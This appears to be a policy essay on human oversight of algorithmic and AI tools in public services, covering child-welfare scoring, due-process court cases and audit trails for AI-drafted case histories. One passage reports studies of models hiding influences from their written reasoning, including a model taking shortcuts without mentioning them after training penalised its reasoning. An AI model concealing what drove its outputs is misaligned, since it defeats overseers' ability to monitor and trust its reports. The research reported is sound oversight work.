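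Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison "purely theoretical". They instead compared 79,725 discretionary referrals from before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, referrals involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children. That gap then fell by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly half, but that result is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent.

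Cheng and colleagues compared staff using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Both findings can be true, since staff using the tool had the smallest gap in the table. A county deciding whether to adopt a score needs the before-and-after comparison. For a county that wants to save money by letting the score decide alone, the comparison by Cheng and colleagues is a strong warning.

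The fall of 3.3 points warrants caution. Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool, still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data analytics company. In the table, where the researchers counted children rather than referrals and used a shorter period before the launch, the gap narrowed by only 0.7 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly figures show that the overall gap dropped sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened again, though the improvement lasted among high-risk referrals.

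They also write that, as far as they know, the launch did not coincide with other changes to screening. But Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) lists two. The county had required a preliminary home visit for every household with a child under 7, but began requiring one only for households with a child under 4 and in a few special cases. Call screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, also began making recommendations. Neither change was obviously about race, but a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate their effects from the tool's.

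The county had hoped that the score would make decisions more consistent. The 2019 evaluation, by a Stanford team, found no such improvement among the 11 screeners who had handled enough referrals both before and after the launch, though with so few people it could have detected only a very large one. Rittenhouse and colleagues later studied 29 screeners and found that racial gaps varied less from screener to screener after the launch. Both findings can be true, because screeners' racial gaps can become more similar while some screeners still investigate far more families than others.

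### How screeners work around the score

In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. The screeners gathered information and formed a view before running the tool, then treated the score as one more fact. One screener had a referral about a mother who was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool recommended closing the referral, but the screener planned to recommend an investigation because an earlier report had made the same allegation. In another case the tool gave a family the maximum score of 20, but the screener wanted to close the referral because the child was already in custody.

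Most of the staff had noticed that families with long records in public systems tended to get high scores, and they adjusted for this. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), an account of the study by the research lab GroupLens, quotes one worker as saying that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Since Black families often have longer records, this habit could narrow the racial gap without anyone intending it. Several staff said they never considered race, while others said they considered it to allow for biased reporting.

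Some of these adjustments rested on guesses about how the tool worked. One screener believed that a family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance. County documentation reported that, for 45 percent of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score, compared with similar families without benefits. A supervisor pointed out that the screener could still have been partly right, because people on welfare more often have other records that raise a score. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), a companion paper by Anna Kawakami and colleagues, reported that staff had little official information about how the tool weighed facts and developed their own theories from experience. Some staff also felt pressure from the organisation to agree with the tool.

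That pressure matters because the county saw disagreement with the tool as a problem. In its 2019 summary, the county reported that staff had investigated only 61 percent of referrals in the mandatory range, which it said limited what the tool could achieve. Managers planned to find out why. If they had simply pushed staff to agree with the tool more often, they might have weakened a check that protected families from wrong scores.

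### A trial in another county

A randomised trial can rule out the other explanations that before-and-after comparisons always leave open. For *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills ran such a trial with another county's child protection agency, where teams of about five people meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could choose to look at a score from 1 to 20, similar to Allegheny's but based only on past child welfare records. They did not have to follow the score, and no score triggered an investigation by default. The teams consulted it in at least 73 percent of decisions.

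Children in the group whose scores the teams could see had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The agency chose different families to investigate, but did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores. The teams' notes suggest they spent more of their discussion on family structure and changes in a family's circumstances, perhaps because the score saved them from piecing together the family's history. The benefits were greatest for complicated referrals.

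This is the best evidence that staff can use a score well without obeying it. The researchers also estimated that the teams did better than the score alone would have, but this is an inference because no families were assigned to the score alone. Only 4 percent of the children were Black, and the apparent narrowing of racial gaps in harm was not statistically significant. The total sample was 4,681 and hospital admissions for injury are uncommon, so the 21 percent figure probably rests on a fairly small number of children. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues also built this county's tool, and she and another of Allegheny's developers lead the research programme that includes the trial.

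It also suggests that the Allegheny results depend on local rules. In Allegheny, much of the change came from the default that sends high scorers to an investigator. The trial county had no such default, and its teams improved by other means. Eiermann notes in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* that most studies of how such tools affect official decisions cover a single place, and calls their wider validity "largely uncertain".

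### Michigan and Poland

Advocates told the Associated Press that they feared what similar tools would do in agencies with little or no human review. Michigan had already provided an example, though in unemployment insurance rather than child protection.

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records and, when they didn't match, sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked. If no satisfactory reply came within about ten days, the system could declare the person guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread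 them over a year.

The agency later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the system had made without staff involvement, and 93 percent were wrong. Among the cases it reviewed in which staff had played some part, 44 percent were wrong. Human involvement may have cut the error rate by about half, though the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. Even with staff involved, the fraud findings were still wrong nearly half the time. Staff usually had only the same mismatch and unanswered questionnaire that the system had used, so they had little information to help them correct it.

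The people accused sued, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. That October, the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a 24-item questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The third profile was for people rated furthest from finding work, who often got very little help. In every case, a clerk entered the answers and could change the profile. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, clerks did so in 0.58 percent of cases. They had little time for each person, and some worried about having to justify a change to their managers.

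That figure doesn't prove the profiles were wrong, but it is hard to believe that 24 answers described more than 99 percent of people correctly. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the system lacked a proper basis in statute, and the government abolished it in 2019.

Allegheny's screeners spent an average of 25 to 35 minutes on a referral, according to Cheng and Chouldechova, though the county estimates 30 to 60. They could check the original records, and their supervisors often departed from the score. The Polish clerks had the same formal power to disagree but fewer ways to use it.

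### Does human oversight give bad tools cover?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed tools look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person overseeing the tool instead of showing that it works, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposed that an agency have to justify using the tool at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it.

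The Allegheny research and the trial count against the first part of this argument as a general rule. Staff in both places used the score selectively, and in Allegheny they often compensated when it was too low. But evidence from Michigan and Poland supports Green, and even in Allegheny, staff investigated most of the families that the faulty tool had wrongly flagged for mandatory investigation.

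Green's second point is stronger. Homeland Security has avoided the high-impact label for some of its AI by pointing to human review, and British ministers have defended the asylum summariser in similar terms. Neither first published evidence that officials catch the tools' errors. Removing the caseworker would make matters worse, as it did in Michigan, and Green doesn't argue for full automation. The useful part of his proposal is that agencies would have to show that human review works. Allegheny could produce evidence about its own staff because it recorded the scores they saw and gave researchers access to those records. An agency without such evidence shouldn't be able to count its caseworkers as a safeguard.

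### When the model writes what the caseworker reads

The invented county's model produces a one-page family history instead of a score. A screener who disagrees with a score of 18 can override it, but if the history leaves out a grandmother who has looked after the children before, nothing on the page would reveal the omission. The screener may then make a decision that is sensible given the history but still wrong.

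Allegheny's staff could correct the score because they had another source of information. De-Arteaga and colleagues wrote that if the tool had shown the facts behind each score, staff might have noticed the fault. But staff might also have trusted this summary of the data and stopped examining the original records, which would have led to more omission errors. A family history written for screeners who lack the time to read the file is that kind of summary.

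A family's history should in one respect be easier to check than a forecast, because the facts about the past are already in the file, while nobody knows on the day of a referral whether a court will remove the child. Much of the research on automation bias concerns tasks like checking a history, where a correct answer exists but people fail to look for it.

Research on social workers and language models is still thin. *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) is a participatory design study with practitioners, a method better suited to learning what they want from AI than to measuring how many of its errors they miss. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, spoke to social workers at 17 councils about AI tools that transcribe meetings and draft notes, and reported its findings in 2026. Many said the tools saved them time and let them pay more attention to clients during meetings.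 But some had found serious mistakes, including a reference to suicidal thoughts that the client had never expressed. Staff also differed widely in how long they spent checking a draft.

These were interviews, so they can't show how often such errors occur or how many get through. The social workers had also been in the meetings, so they could spot a made-up sentence from memory and had some chance of noticing a missing one. The invented county's screeners can't check a history against their own memory, because it is drawn from ten years of other people's notes.

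A randomised experiment published in 2026 also tested advice from a language model, with caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers answered difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. Those without help got 49 percent right. Others saw suggestions from a chatbot, and the researchers varied the share that were correct from 53 to 100 percent. The most accurate suggestions raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points, to about 76 percent. On questions that caseworkers usually found easy, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

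The caseworkers rejected a lot of good advice and accepted a lot of bad advice. A more accurate chatbot still helped them, which is a fair argument for using one. But they could not reliably tell when to trust it, even though they could see its suggestion next to the other possible answers, and noticing that a fact is missing is probably harder.

### How many omissions get through

Suppose the county's model omits an essential fact from 2 percent of its histories. In a year with 10,000 referrals, that makes 200 faulty histories. If screeners catch 40 percent, they correct 80, and the other 120 reach a supervisor who has no reason to suspect anything.

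The 40 percent depends mostly on how often screeners open the file. They might open it for half of all referrals and find the missing fact in 80 percent of the faulty histories they check, which gives 40 percent overall. If a busy winter means they open only one file in ten, they will catch 8 percent and miss 184 faulty histories, even though the model hasn't changed.

A better model might not help as much as its error rate suggests. At an omission rate of 0.5 percent there would be 50 faulty histories a year, but screeners who rarely find a mistake may stop looking. If they caught 10 percent, 45 would get through. That is still far fewer than 120, so the county should want the better model, but it shouldn't assume that screeners will keep catching 40 percent.

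Even 184 families a year could be an improvement on current practice. If screeners who skim long files now miss an essential fact in 5 percent of referrals, that affects 500. There may be another benefit too. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams seem to have made better decisions once they spent less effort piecing together a family's history.

The county can preserve some of the independence that Allegheny's screeners had:

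- Screeners read the new allegation and the last investigator's report, and write down a provisional view, before the history appears.
- Each statement in the history links to the page it came from, which makes false statements quick to check.
- The history lists the records that the model received and their dates, so that a gap of three years is visible.
- For a random share of referrals, the screener gets no history and has time to read the whole file. This keeps the skill alive and gives the county something to compare.

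Links don't help screeners find omissions, because a missing fact has no link. The county will also have to pay for the checking. If screeners spend 15 minutes in the file for each of 10,000 referrals a year, they will spend 2,500 hours, or about 1.4 full-time jobs. A vendor's estimate of the time its product saves may well leave out the checking time.

### Measuring whether staff catch errors

The most direct test is to plant errors. Each week a reviewer removes one essential fact from each of a few histories before the screeners see them, and records it. If the screener doesn't notice, the reviewer puts the fact back before the supervisor decides, so the test never affects a family. After a few months the county can work out what share of the planted errors its staff caught.

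A small test gives only a rough estimate. If staff catch 20 of 50 planted omissions, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 28 to 54 percent, so between about 92 and 145 of the 200 faulty histories would get through. The result also depends on what the reviewer removes. A screener will more easily notice that the only arrest is missing from a two-page file than that one relative is missing from a 300-page file. Real omissions may be subtler than planted ones, and staff who know that a test is under way will check more carefully than usual. The county should tell staff that it plants errors, because secret tests would damage trust, but it should not tell them when. It should also promise not to use the results to discipline individuals.

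Time per case is easier to collect because the software already records it. Very short times are good evidence that no check took place. If the typical screener has the original file open for 90 seconds, they aren't reading ten years of notes. Longer times are much weaker evidence that checks happened, because a screener may leave a file open during a phone call. Managers can also mistake a fall in time per case for pure gain. The Home Office's figure for the time its asylum summaries saved doesn't separate wasted effort from checking.

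Override rates are the figure that agencies quote most often, and they are the easiest to misread. Even for one tool with one kind of flag, the answer depends on who counts. These are the published figures for Allegheny's "mandatory" flag:

| Source | Period | Flags that did not lead to an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | August 2016 to December 2017 | 34% |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | December 2016 to July 2018 | 37% |
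| Allegheny County Department of Human Services | December 2016 to November 2018 | 39% |
| Cheng and colleagues | August 2016 to May 2018 | 21% |

The lowest figure comes from a team that counted children instead of referrals, used the recalculated scores, and worked from data that the county later corrected. If an overseer compares two agencies' override rates without checking such details, any difference may come from how the rates were calculated.

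A very low override rate, as in Poland, is a reason to investigate, although a very accurate tool would also have a low rate. A high rate may mean that staff are catching errors or that they are ignoring good advice. Staff can also avoid an override by changing the tool's inputs. A Polish clerk who disagreed with a profile could have reworded a question and asked it again until the answers produced a different profile, and the records would have shown the clerk agreeing with the tool.

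The family histories have no overrides to count, so the county should instead record how many corrections screeners make and what was wrong each time. If corrections fall from 80 a year to 10, the model may have improved or the screeners may have stopped checking. The county can find out by having someone check a random sample of uncorrected histories against the complete files.

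## Giving people notice, reasons and an appeal

If a caseworker misses a model's mistake, the person it affects may be the only one who can catch it. A mother, for example, knows who looked after her children in 2021, even if her file is wrong. But she can get the mistake corrected only if she learns of the decision, can see the reasons for it, and can reach someone with the power to change it.

In the United States these three conditions come mainly from the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take away life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Courts treat benefits that someone already receives, and many public jobs, as property. To decide how much process a person gets, courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, which weighs what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much the safeguard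 would burden the government. Michigan's MiDAS often failed to give notice, because people never saw its questionnaires. Most of the court cases about scores concern reasons and appeals.

### Houston's secret teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with a "value-added" score, which compared the growth in their pupils' test results with the state average. SAS, a software company, calculated the scores and kept its method secret, even from the district. A score of −2.01 put a teacher in the lowest of five bands, and −1.99 put her in the band above. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

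*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a 2017 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, explains why a teacher could not fight a low score. The district never checked the figures from SAS, the company that calculated the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. The district also told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone and other teachers' scores might change. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the scores to verify her own.

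The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court held that this was unfair. The judge reasoned that teachers needed the same chance to check their scores. SAS was entitled to its trade secrets, but the district could not dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could check. The proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

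The ruling let this claim go to trial but did not decide it. The teachers lost their other claims, including one that the scores were too poor a measure of teaching to be rational. Education Week (2017) reported that the method put teachers of high-achieving pupils and of pupils learning English at risk of lower scores. The judge responded to the teachers' claim that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Under this ruling, an agency may use a crude measure as long as people can check how their results were calculated. The district settled in October 2017. It agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the AFT, a national teachers' union.

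### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho sets a yearly budget for each adult with a developmental disability who receives care at home or in the community. An assessor visits and fills in a form, and software calculates the budget from the answers. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted for her other needs. The ACLU of Idaho, which represented people whose budgets the state cut in 2011, says in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state called its reasons for the cuts trade secrets.

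Once the state had to disclose the formula, it proved easy to read and badly made. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) reports that the developers started with 3,512 records and could use only 733. (The court put the loss at 66 percent, which seems to leave out about 1,300 records that the developers discarded first.) State officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of people budgets that were too small, but they never checked which people. Until the state abolished the practice, staff would reconsider a budget on request, and they raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. People with unusually low budgets were probably more likely to ask, so this is not the tool's overall error rate, but it does suggest that the reviews were worthwhile.

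The appeal process that remained gave people little chance:

- Officials would raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase that nobody had defined in writing, and they refused requests without giving reasons.
- A hearing officer could send a case back to the official who had decided it, but could not change the budget.
- The state did not let people use the assessment booklet at a hearing, because its publisher held the copyright. A person could not prove that the assessor had scored a page wrongly without showing the page.
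- Nobody paid for help with an appeal. When a lawyer asked how the state made sure that people with no family or advocate could appeal, a programme manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the tool was unreliable and violated due process by arbitrarily depriving people of their benefits. He ordered the state to improve and test it, define "health and safety", and let people use the relevant parts of the booklet. The state also had to find each person a competent helper who had committed to the appeal before it could confirm a cut.

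The judge also rejected the state's third version of the notice. An assessor who lowered someone's score could tick a box saying she had "verified" a change, without naming the person or document that had persuaded her. The recipient would then not know what evidence to dispute. An AI-written history creates the same problem whenever it states a fact without its source.

Idaho agreed in a settlement to replace the tool, but missed the court's deadline of June 2022. The publisher of the replacement refused to let participants see its manual. A magistrate judge found that withholding the manual throughout an appeal "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as the ACLU of Idaho reported, and the publisher stopped working with the state. Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt for the wider delay in *K.W. v. Armstrong*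 (2025), but accepted that nobody had foreseen the dispute over the manual when choosing the tool. The state has kept each person's budget at its highest level since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. An agency buying a frontier model can avoid this problem by asking the vendor, before signing, what a person who appeals will be allowed to see.

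### Arkansas's home-care hours

For about 17 years, nurses employed by Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, should get. In January 2016 the state began using a formula instead, which sorted people into 23 tiers based on a 286-question assessment. Nurses could not move someone they thought was in the wrong tier. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with all daily activities, had his care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Kemp (2017) cites the plaintiffs' figures, drawn from state data, that 47 percent of people lost hours and 43 percent gained some.

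The Arkansas Supreme Court ruled on whether the state had given proper notice of the formula, and did not decide whether the formula was fair. State law requires an agency to describe a new rule in a public notice before adopting it. The state's notice covered the merger of two care programmes and a pay rise for carers but left out the new way of allocating hours, which appeared elsewhere in a 242-page packet. The state also told people in writing that they would "continue to receive the same services". The court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven people who had sued, because they would probably win their claim that the notice was inadequate. In May 2018 a lower court barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services.

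The state then adopted the same formula by emergency rule. The lower court blocked that too and found the state in contempt, but the Supreme Court overruled it because the state had followed the procedure for emergencies, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The lower court lifted its ban after the state adopted a further rule correctly, Justia reports. The state could not simply return to the old system, because a federal Medicaid official had ruled out letting nurses allocate hours at their discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. In January 2019 Arkansas moved to a different tool, which also uses an algorithm and tiers. The people who sued gained time and a public notice, which was the most that the right they relied on could give them.

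In 2016 a federal judge hearing constitutional claims ordered Arkansas to explain each cut in plain terms, referring to the method and to the person's own health conditions. *Elder v. Gillespie* (Smith, 2022), an appeals court opinion, recounts that order and describes three people who appealed against cuts under the new tool. The state should have continued their care until a hearing, but they went without services for two or three months, which state officials called a mistake. The appeals court let their suit proceed because the state reassesses everyone each year and could do the same again.

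In August 2025 the same appeals court ruled against a Nebraska woman who had lost Medicaid after a notice that she considered inadequate. The court found no continuing violation, so the state's immunity from suit protected the officials, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. Federal appeals courts disagree on this question. A legislature can give the state's own appeal body the power to restore lost benefits, so that people don't have to depend on how federal courts answer it.

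### A secret score in a Wisconsin sentence

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a 2013 drive-by shooting and received a six-year prison sentence. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool. Its maker would not disclose how the tool weighed Loomis's answers and criminal record.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score at sentencing even though its method was secret. The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the facts used to calculate the score, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But they ruled that judges may not rely on a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that are enough to support the sentence. Any report containing a score must also carry written warnings, including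 that the method is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about bias against minority defendants.

The Houston judge mentioned *Loomis* in a footnote, describing the score there as a "non-determinative factor". The two rulings are formally compatible, because Houston had used its score to define which teachers were ineffective. But Wisconsin's compromise, which lets judges see the score alongside a general warning, is hard to defend in practice. A judge has no need to see a score that changes nothing, and if the score does influence the sentence, a general warning won't help the judge find an error in one man's result. Even Allegheny's staff, who could look up the original records, investigated most of the families that a fault had wrongly flagged.

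### Two European rulings on credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally forbids decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. When an exception applies, the person can usually still contest the result and ask for a human to step in. An organisation might hope to avoid these rules by having an employee make the final decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder to avoid explaining a score by saying that someone else made the decision. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company might have owed her an explanation,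 because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the credit agency had actually used her data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The agency might do better to tell her how much different data would have changed the outcome. If it claimed trade secrecy, it had to give the material to a regulator or court, which would decide what she could see.

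When the supervisor in the invented county asks a model to rank referrals from 1 to 20, the ranking is very like SCHUFA's score. Under EU law, it could count as a decision if screeners relied on it heavily. A one-page history is harder to classify because it contains no score.

| Case | Where the right comes from | Outcome | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | US Constitution | Teachers could take their claim about unverifiable scores to trial | A trial court's ruling, which other courts may follow or ignore |
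| Idaho | US Constitution | The state had to fix the tool and rebuild the appeal process | Idaho's programme, but an earlier appeal ruling on its notices binds federal courts in nine western states |
| Arkansas (*Ledgerwood*) | State law on making rules | The formula stopped until the state gave proper notice | Arkansas agencies adopting rules |
| *Loomis* | US Constitution | The court allowed the secret score, with limits and warnings | Wisconsin sentencing |
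| SCHUFA | EU legislation | A score can itself be the decision | The whole EU, including most public bodies |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | EU legislation | The person gets a usable explanation | The whole EU, including most public bodies |

### What counts as a reason when a model took part

None of these six cases involved a language model. The most prominent 2026 ruling that did involve one, on the humanities grants, was based on officials' authority and on discrimination, so it does not settle what reasons an agency must give after using a language model.

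When an agency uses a formula, the calculation can itself explain the decision. Once Idaho had disclosed its budget tool, a person could see the $3,190.68 deduction for age, check that the assessor had entered the right age, and redo the sum. If someone asks a frontier model why it described a mother's supervision as poor, its answer will be fluent but may not reflect what led to that description, because the model generates the answer as a separate output.

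Researchers can add a known influence to a question and check how often it appears in the model's explanation of its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about 25 percent of the time.

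That model is now old, but Google described a related problem in October 2026, in "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely". In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google published this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so the 36.4 percent reflects the training mistake, not ordinary use. An agency that buys a model usually can't tell whether the developer made a similar mistake.

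Officials' reasons are unreliable too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, and shoppers tended to choose the one furthest to the right, but they said they chose it for its quality. In American administrative law, judges ask whether the reasons an agency gave at the time support its decision, and they rarely question officials about their private thinking. By that standard, reasons drafted by a model are as good as any others if the evidence supports them and an official adopts them.

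That argument is mostly right, and it means that an appeal body can check the stated reasons against the file without having to explain a neural network. But this works only if the official really adopted those reasons. She can be questioned at a hearing about what she read, while a model's answers about itself would be weak evidence. Writing reasons can also force people to notice that their case is weak. But a model will draft equally polished reasons for opposite decisions, so good prose is no longer much evidence that anyone thought the case through.

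Checking the stated reasons also won't expose a hidden influence, such as a family's surname. To find one, the agency needs tests that change one detail at a time. Courts normally review only the reasons an agency gives, but they look further when the evidence points to a pretext. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed that it was contrived. An agency using a model has to create such a record deliberately.

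### The record an appeal body needs

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a continuous log of a model's use that covers technical changes and human decisions, such as who approved a new version. They imagine a hospital where a model drafts doctors' notes and patients start missing follow-up tests. To investigate, the hospital would need to know which version was running, what instructions it had, and how often doctors accepted its drafts almost unchanged. They argue that in many organisations this information is scattered across vendor documents, software settings and emails.

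Their log is hard to falsify because each entry includes a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later alters an entry, the codes stop matching. To protect privacy, the log can store only these codes and a summary, with the full text held elsewhere. The agency has to keep that text too, because a code can be used to check that a document is unaltered but not to recover its contents. Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that a log shows the order of events but not what caused them. They built a small prototype but did not try it in a real dispute.

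An appeal body needs to see the standing instructions an agency gives a model, because their wording can change the model's answers. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, calls these instructions a layer of policy and argues that agencies should be able to trace each output to the exact wording behind it. In a pilot, Mushkani gave one model 50 short dilemmas about street design and changed only the instructions. The model recommended a compromise in 24 percent of cases when the instructions came from a single author, and in about half when they were drawn from a collection by many community members. Fifty questions about streets can't predict how much wording would matter for family histories.

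For each case, the agency should keep:

- The source documents as they stood that day, with a list of which ones the software sent to the model.
- The standing instructions then in force, and who had approved them.
- The exact model version and its settings, including any that control how much its outputs vary.
- The full output, along with any earlier drafts that staff rejected.
- What the official changed, and the official's own reasons for the decision.

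### One family's appeal

In the invented county, a parent probably has no right to appeal a screener's decision to send an investigator. In many US states, a parent can appeal later if officials find neglect and list the parent on a register that some employers check. An error in the history may therefore go unchallenged for months.

Suppose a neighbour reports that a seven-year-old boy was at home alone one evening in March. The screener gives the investigator a family history that contains the sentence "Mother has repeatedly left the child alone." The investigator finds neglect, citing a pattern. The mother works at a nursery and will lose her job if her name goes on the register.

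If the county told her only that it had "reviewed the family's history", she would have to guess what the finding was based on. The county should tell her which evening the finding concerns and what evidence supports it, explain that staff used a history written by AI, and enclose a copy of that history. It should also wait for the hearing before adding her name to the register, unless waiting would put children at risk. It should offer her help from someone who knows the process. Idaho now pays and trains support workers to help people with budget appeals.

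She replies that the boy's grandmother was on her way that evening and that there was no earlier occasion. The hearing officer opens the record:

| Item | What the officer finds |
|---|---|
| Source documents | Two neighbours reported the same evening in 2023. An investigator closed both reports after finding the grandmother in the flat. The software sent the model the reports but not the closing note, which was in another records system. |
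| Standing instructions | Three weeks before the referral, a manager added the line "Put concerns about supervision first." Nobody else approved it. |
| Model version | The county had tested this version, but before the manager added the line. |
| Full output | "Two reports in 2023 that the child was alone. Outcome not in the records supplied." |
| What the official changed | The screener shortened this to "Mother has repeatedly left the child alone." |

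The model's sentence was accurate. A missing document and a screener's edit created the false pattern. If the county had kept only the final page, the mother might have blamed the model, and the county might have defended a sentence the model never wrote. Asking the model for an explanation would not have helped, because it could only have justified the text it was shown.

To find out whether the missing note mattered, the county could run the same model ten times with the note and ten times without it. The grandmother might appear in nine of the first ten histories and none of the second ten. The EU court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* raised the question of how different data would have changed the result, and this test would answer it by experiment instead of relying on an explanation generated by the model. The test works only if the vendor still offers the same version.

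The officer can decide the appeal without the experiment by setting the supposed pattern aside and asking whether the evidence about the March evening supports a finding of neglect by itself. That evidence includes accounts from the boy and his grandmother, who arrived 40 minutes after his mother left for a shift. If the officer concludes that this was not neglect, he or she must be able to cancel the finding, a power Idaho's hearing officers did not have over budgets. If the officer upholds the finding, the written reasons should cite the documents about that evening and leave the history out.

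## Monitoring, stopping and repairing

When a hearing officer cancels the finding against one mother, the model still writes histories for every other family in the county. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated debts by averaging income, tribunals also cancelled debts one by one. Someone has to notice when separate mistakes share a cause, and someone has to be able to stop the tool and repair the damage. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials carried on for years after receiving specific warnings.

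### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration's benefits office pays parents an advance towards their childcare bills, based on their income. Between 2005 and 2019 the office wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and demanded back everything it had paid them, often tens of thousands of euros.

These demands were so large because of an all-or-nothing rule. A parent had to prove that she had paid the whole bill, including her own share, or lose the benefit for the entire year. For example, a parent might have received €12,000 towards a €13,000 childcare bill but have receipts for only €12,700. She would have had to repay the full €12,000, whereas she would have owed €277 if the office had reduced her benefit in proportion to the missing receipts.

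From 2013 the office used a risk score to choose which applications to check. The model learned from past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official reviewed each high-scoring application but received no explanation of the score. From March 2016 to October 2018 the model used Dutch citizenship as an input and raised the scores of applicants who lacked it. A high score led to a request for documents, and under the all-or-nothing rule a family could lose a year's benefit if a small part of the paperwork was missing.

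Fraud teams also picked people without the model. If they suspected a childminding agency, they could stop payments to all its clients before establishing whether any parents had done something wrong.

| Date | Who | Warning or finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office | The office had wronged one agency's clients and should compensate them | Managers set her memo aside; it became public in 2020 |
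| August 2017 | National Ombudsman | The office had treated 232 families too harshly | The families were still waiting for compensation two years later |
| September 2018 | Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws | Parents had lost benefits without evidence of fraud | Members of parliament pressed for answers |
| October 2019 | Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes | The law allowed the office to reduce benefits in proportion | The all-or-nothing rule ended |
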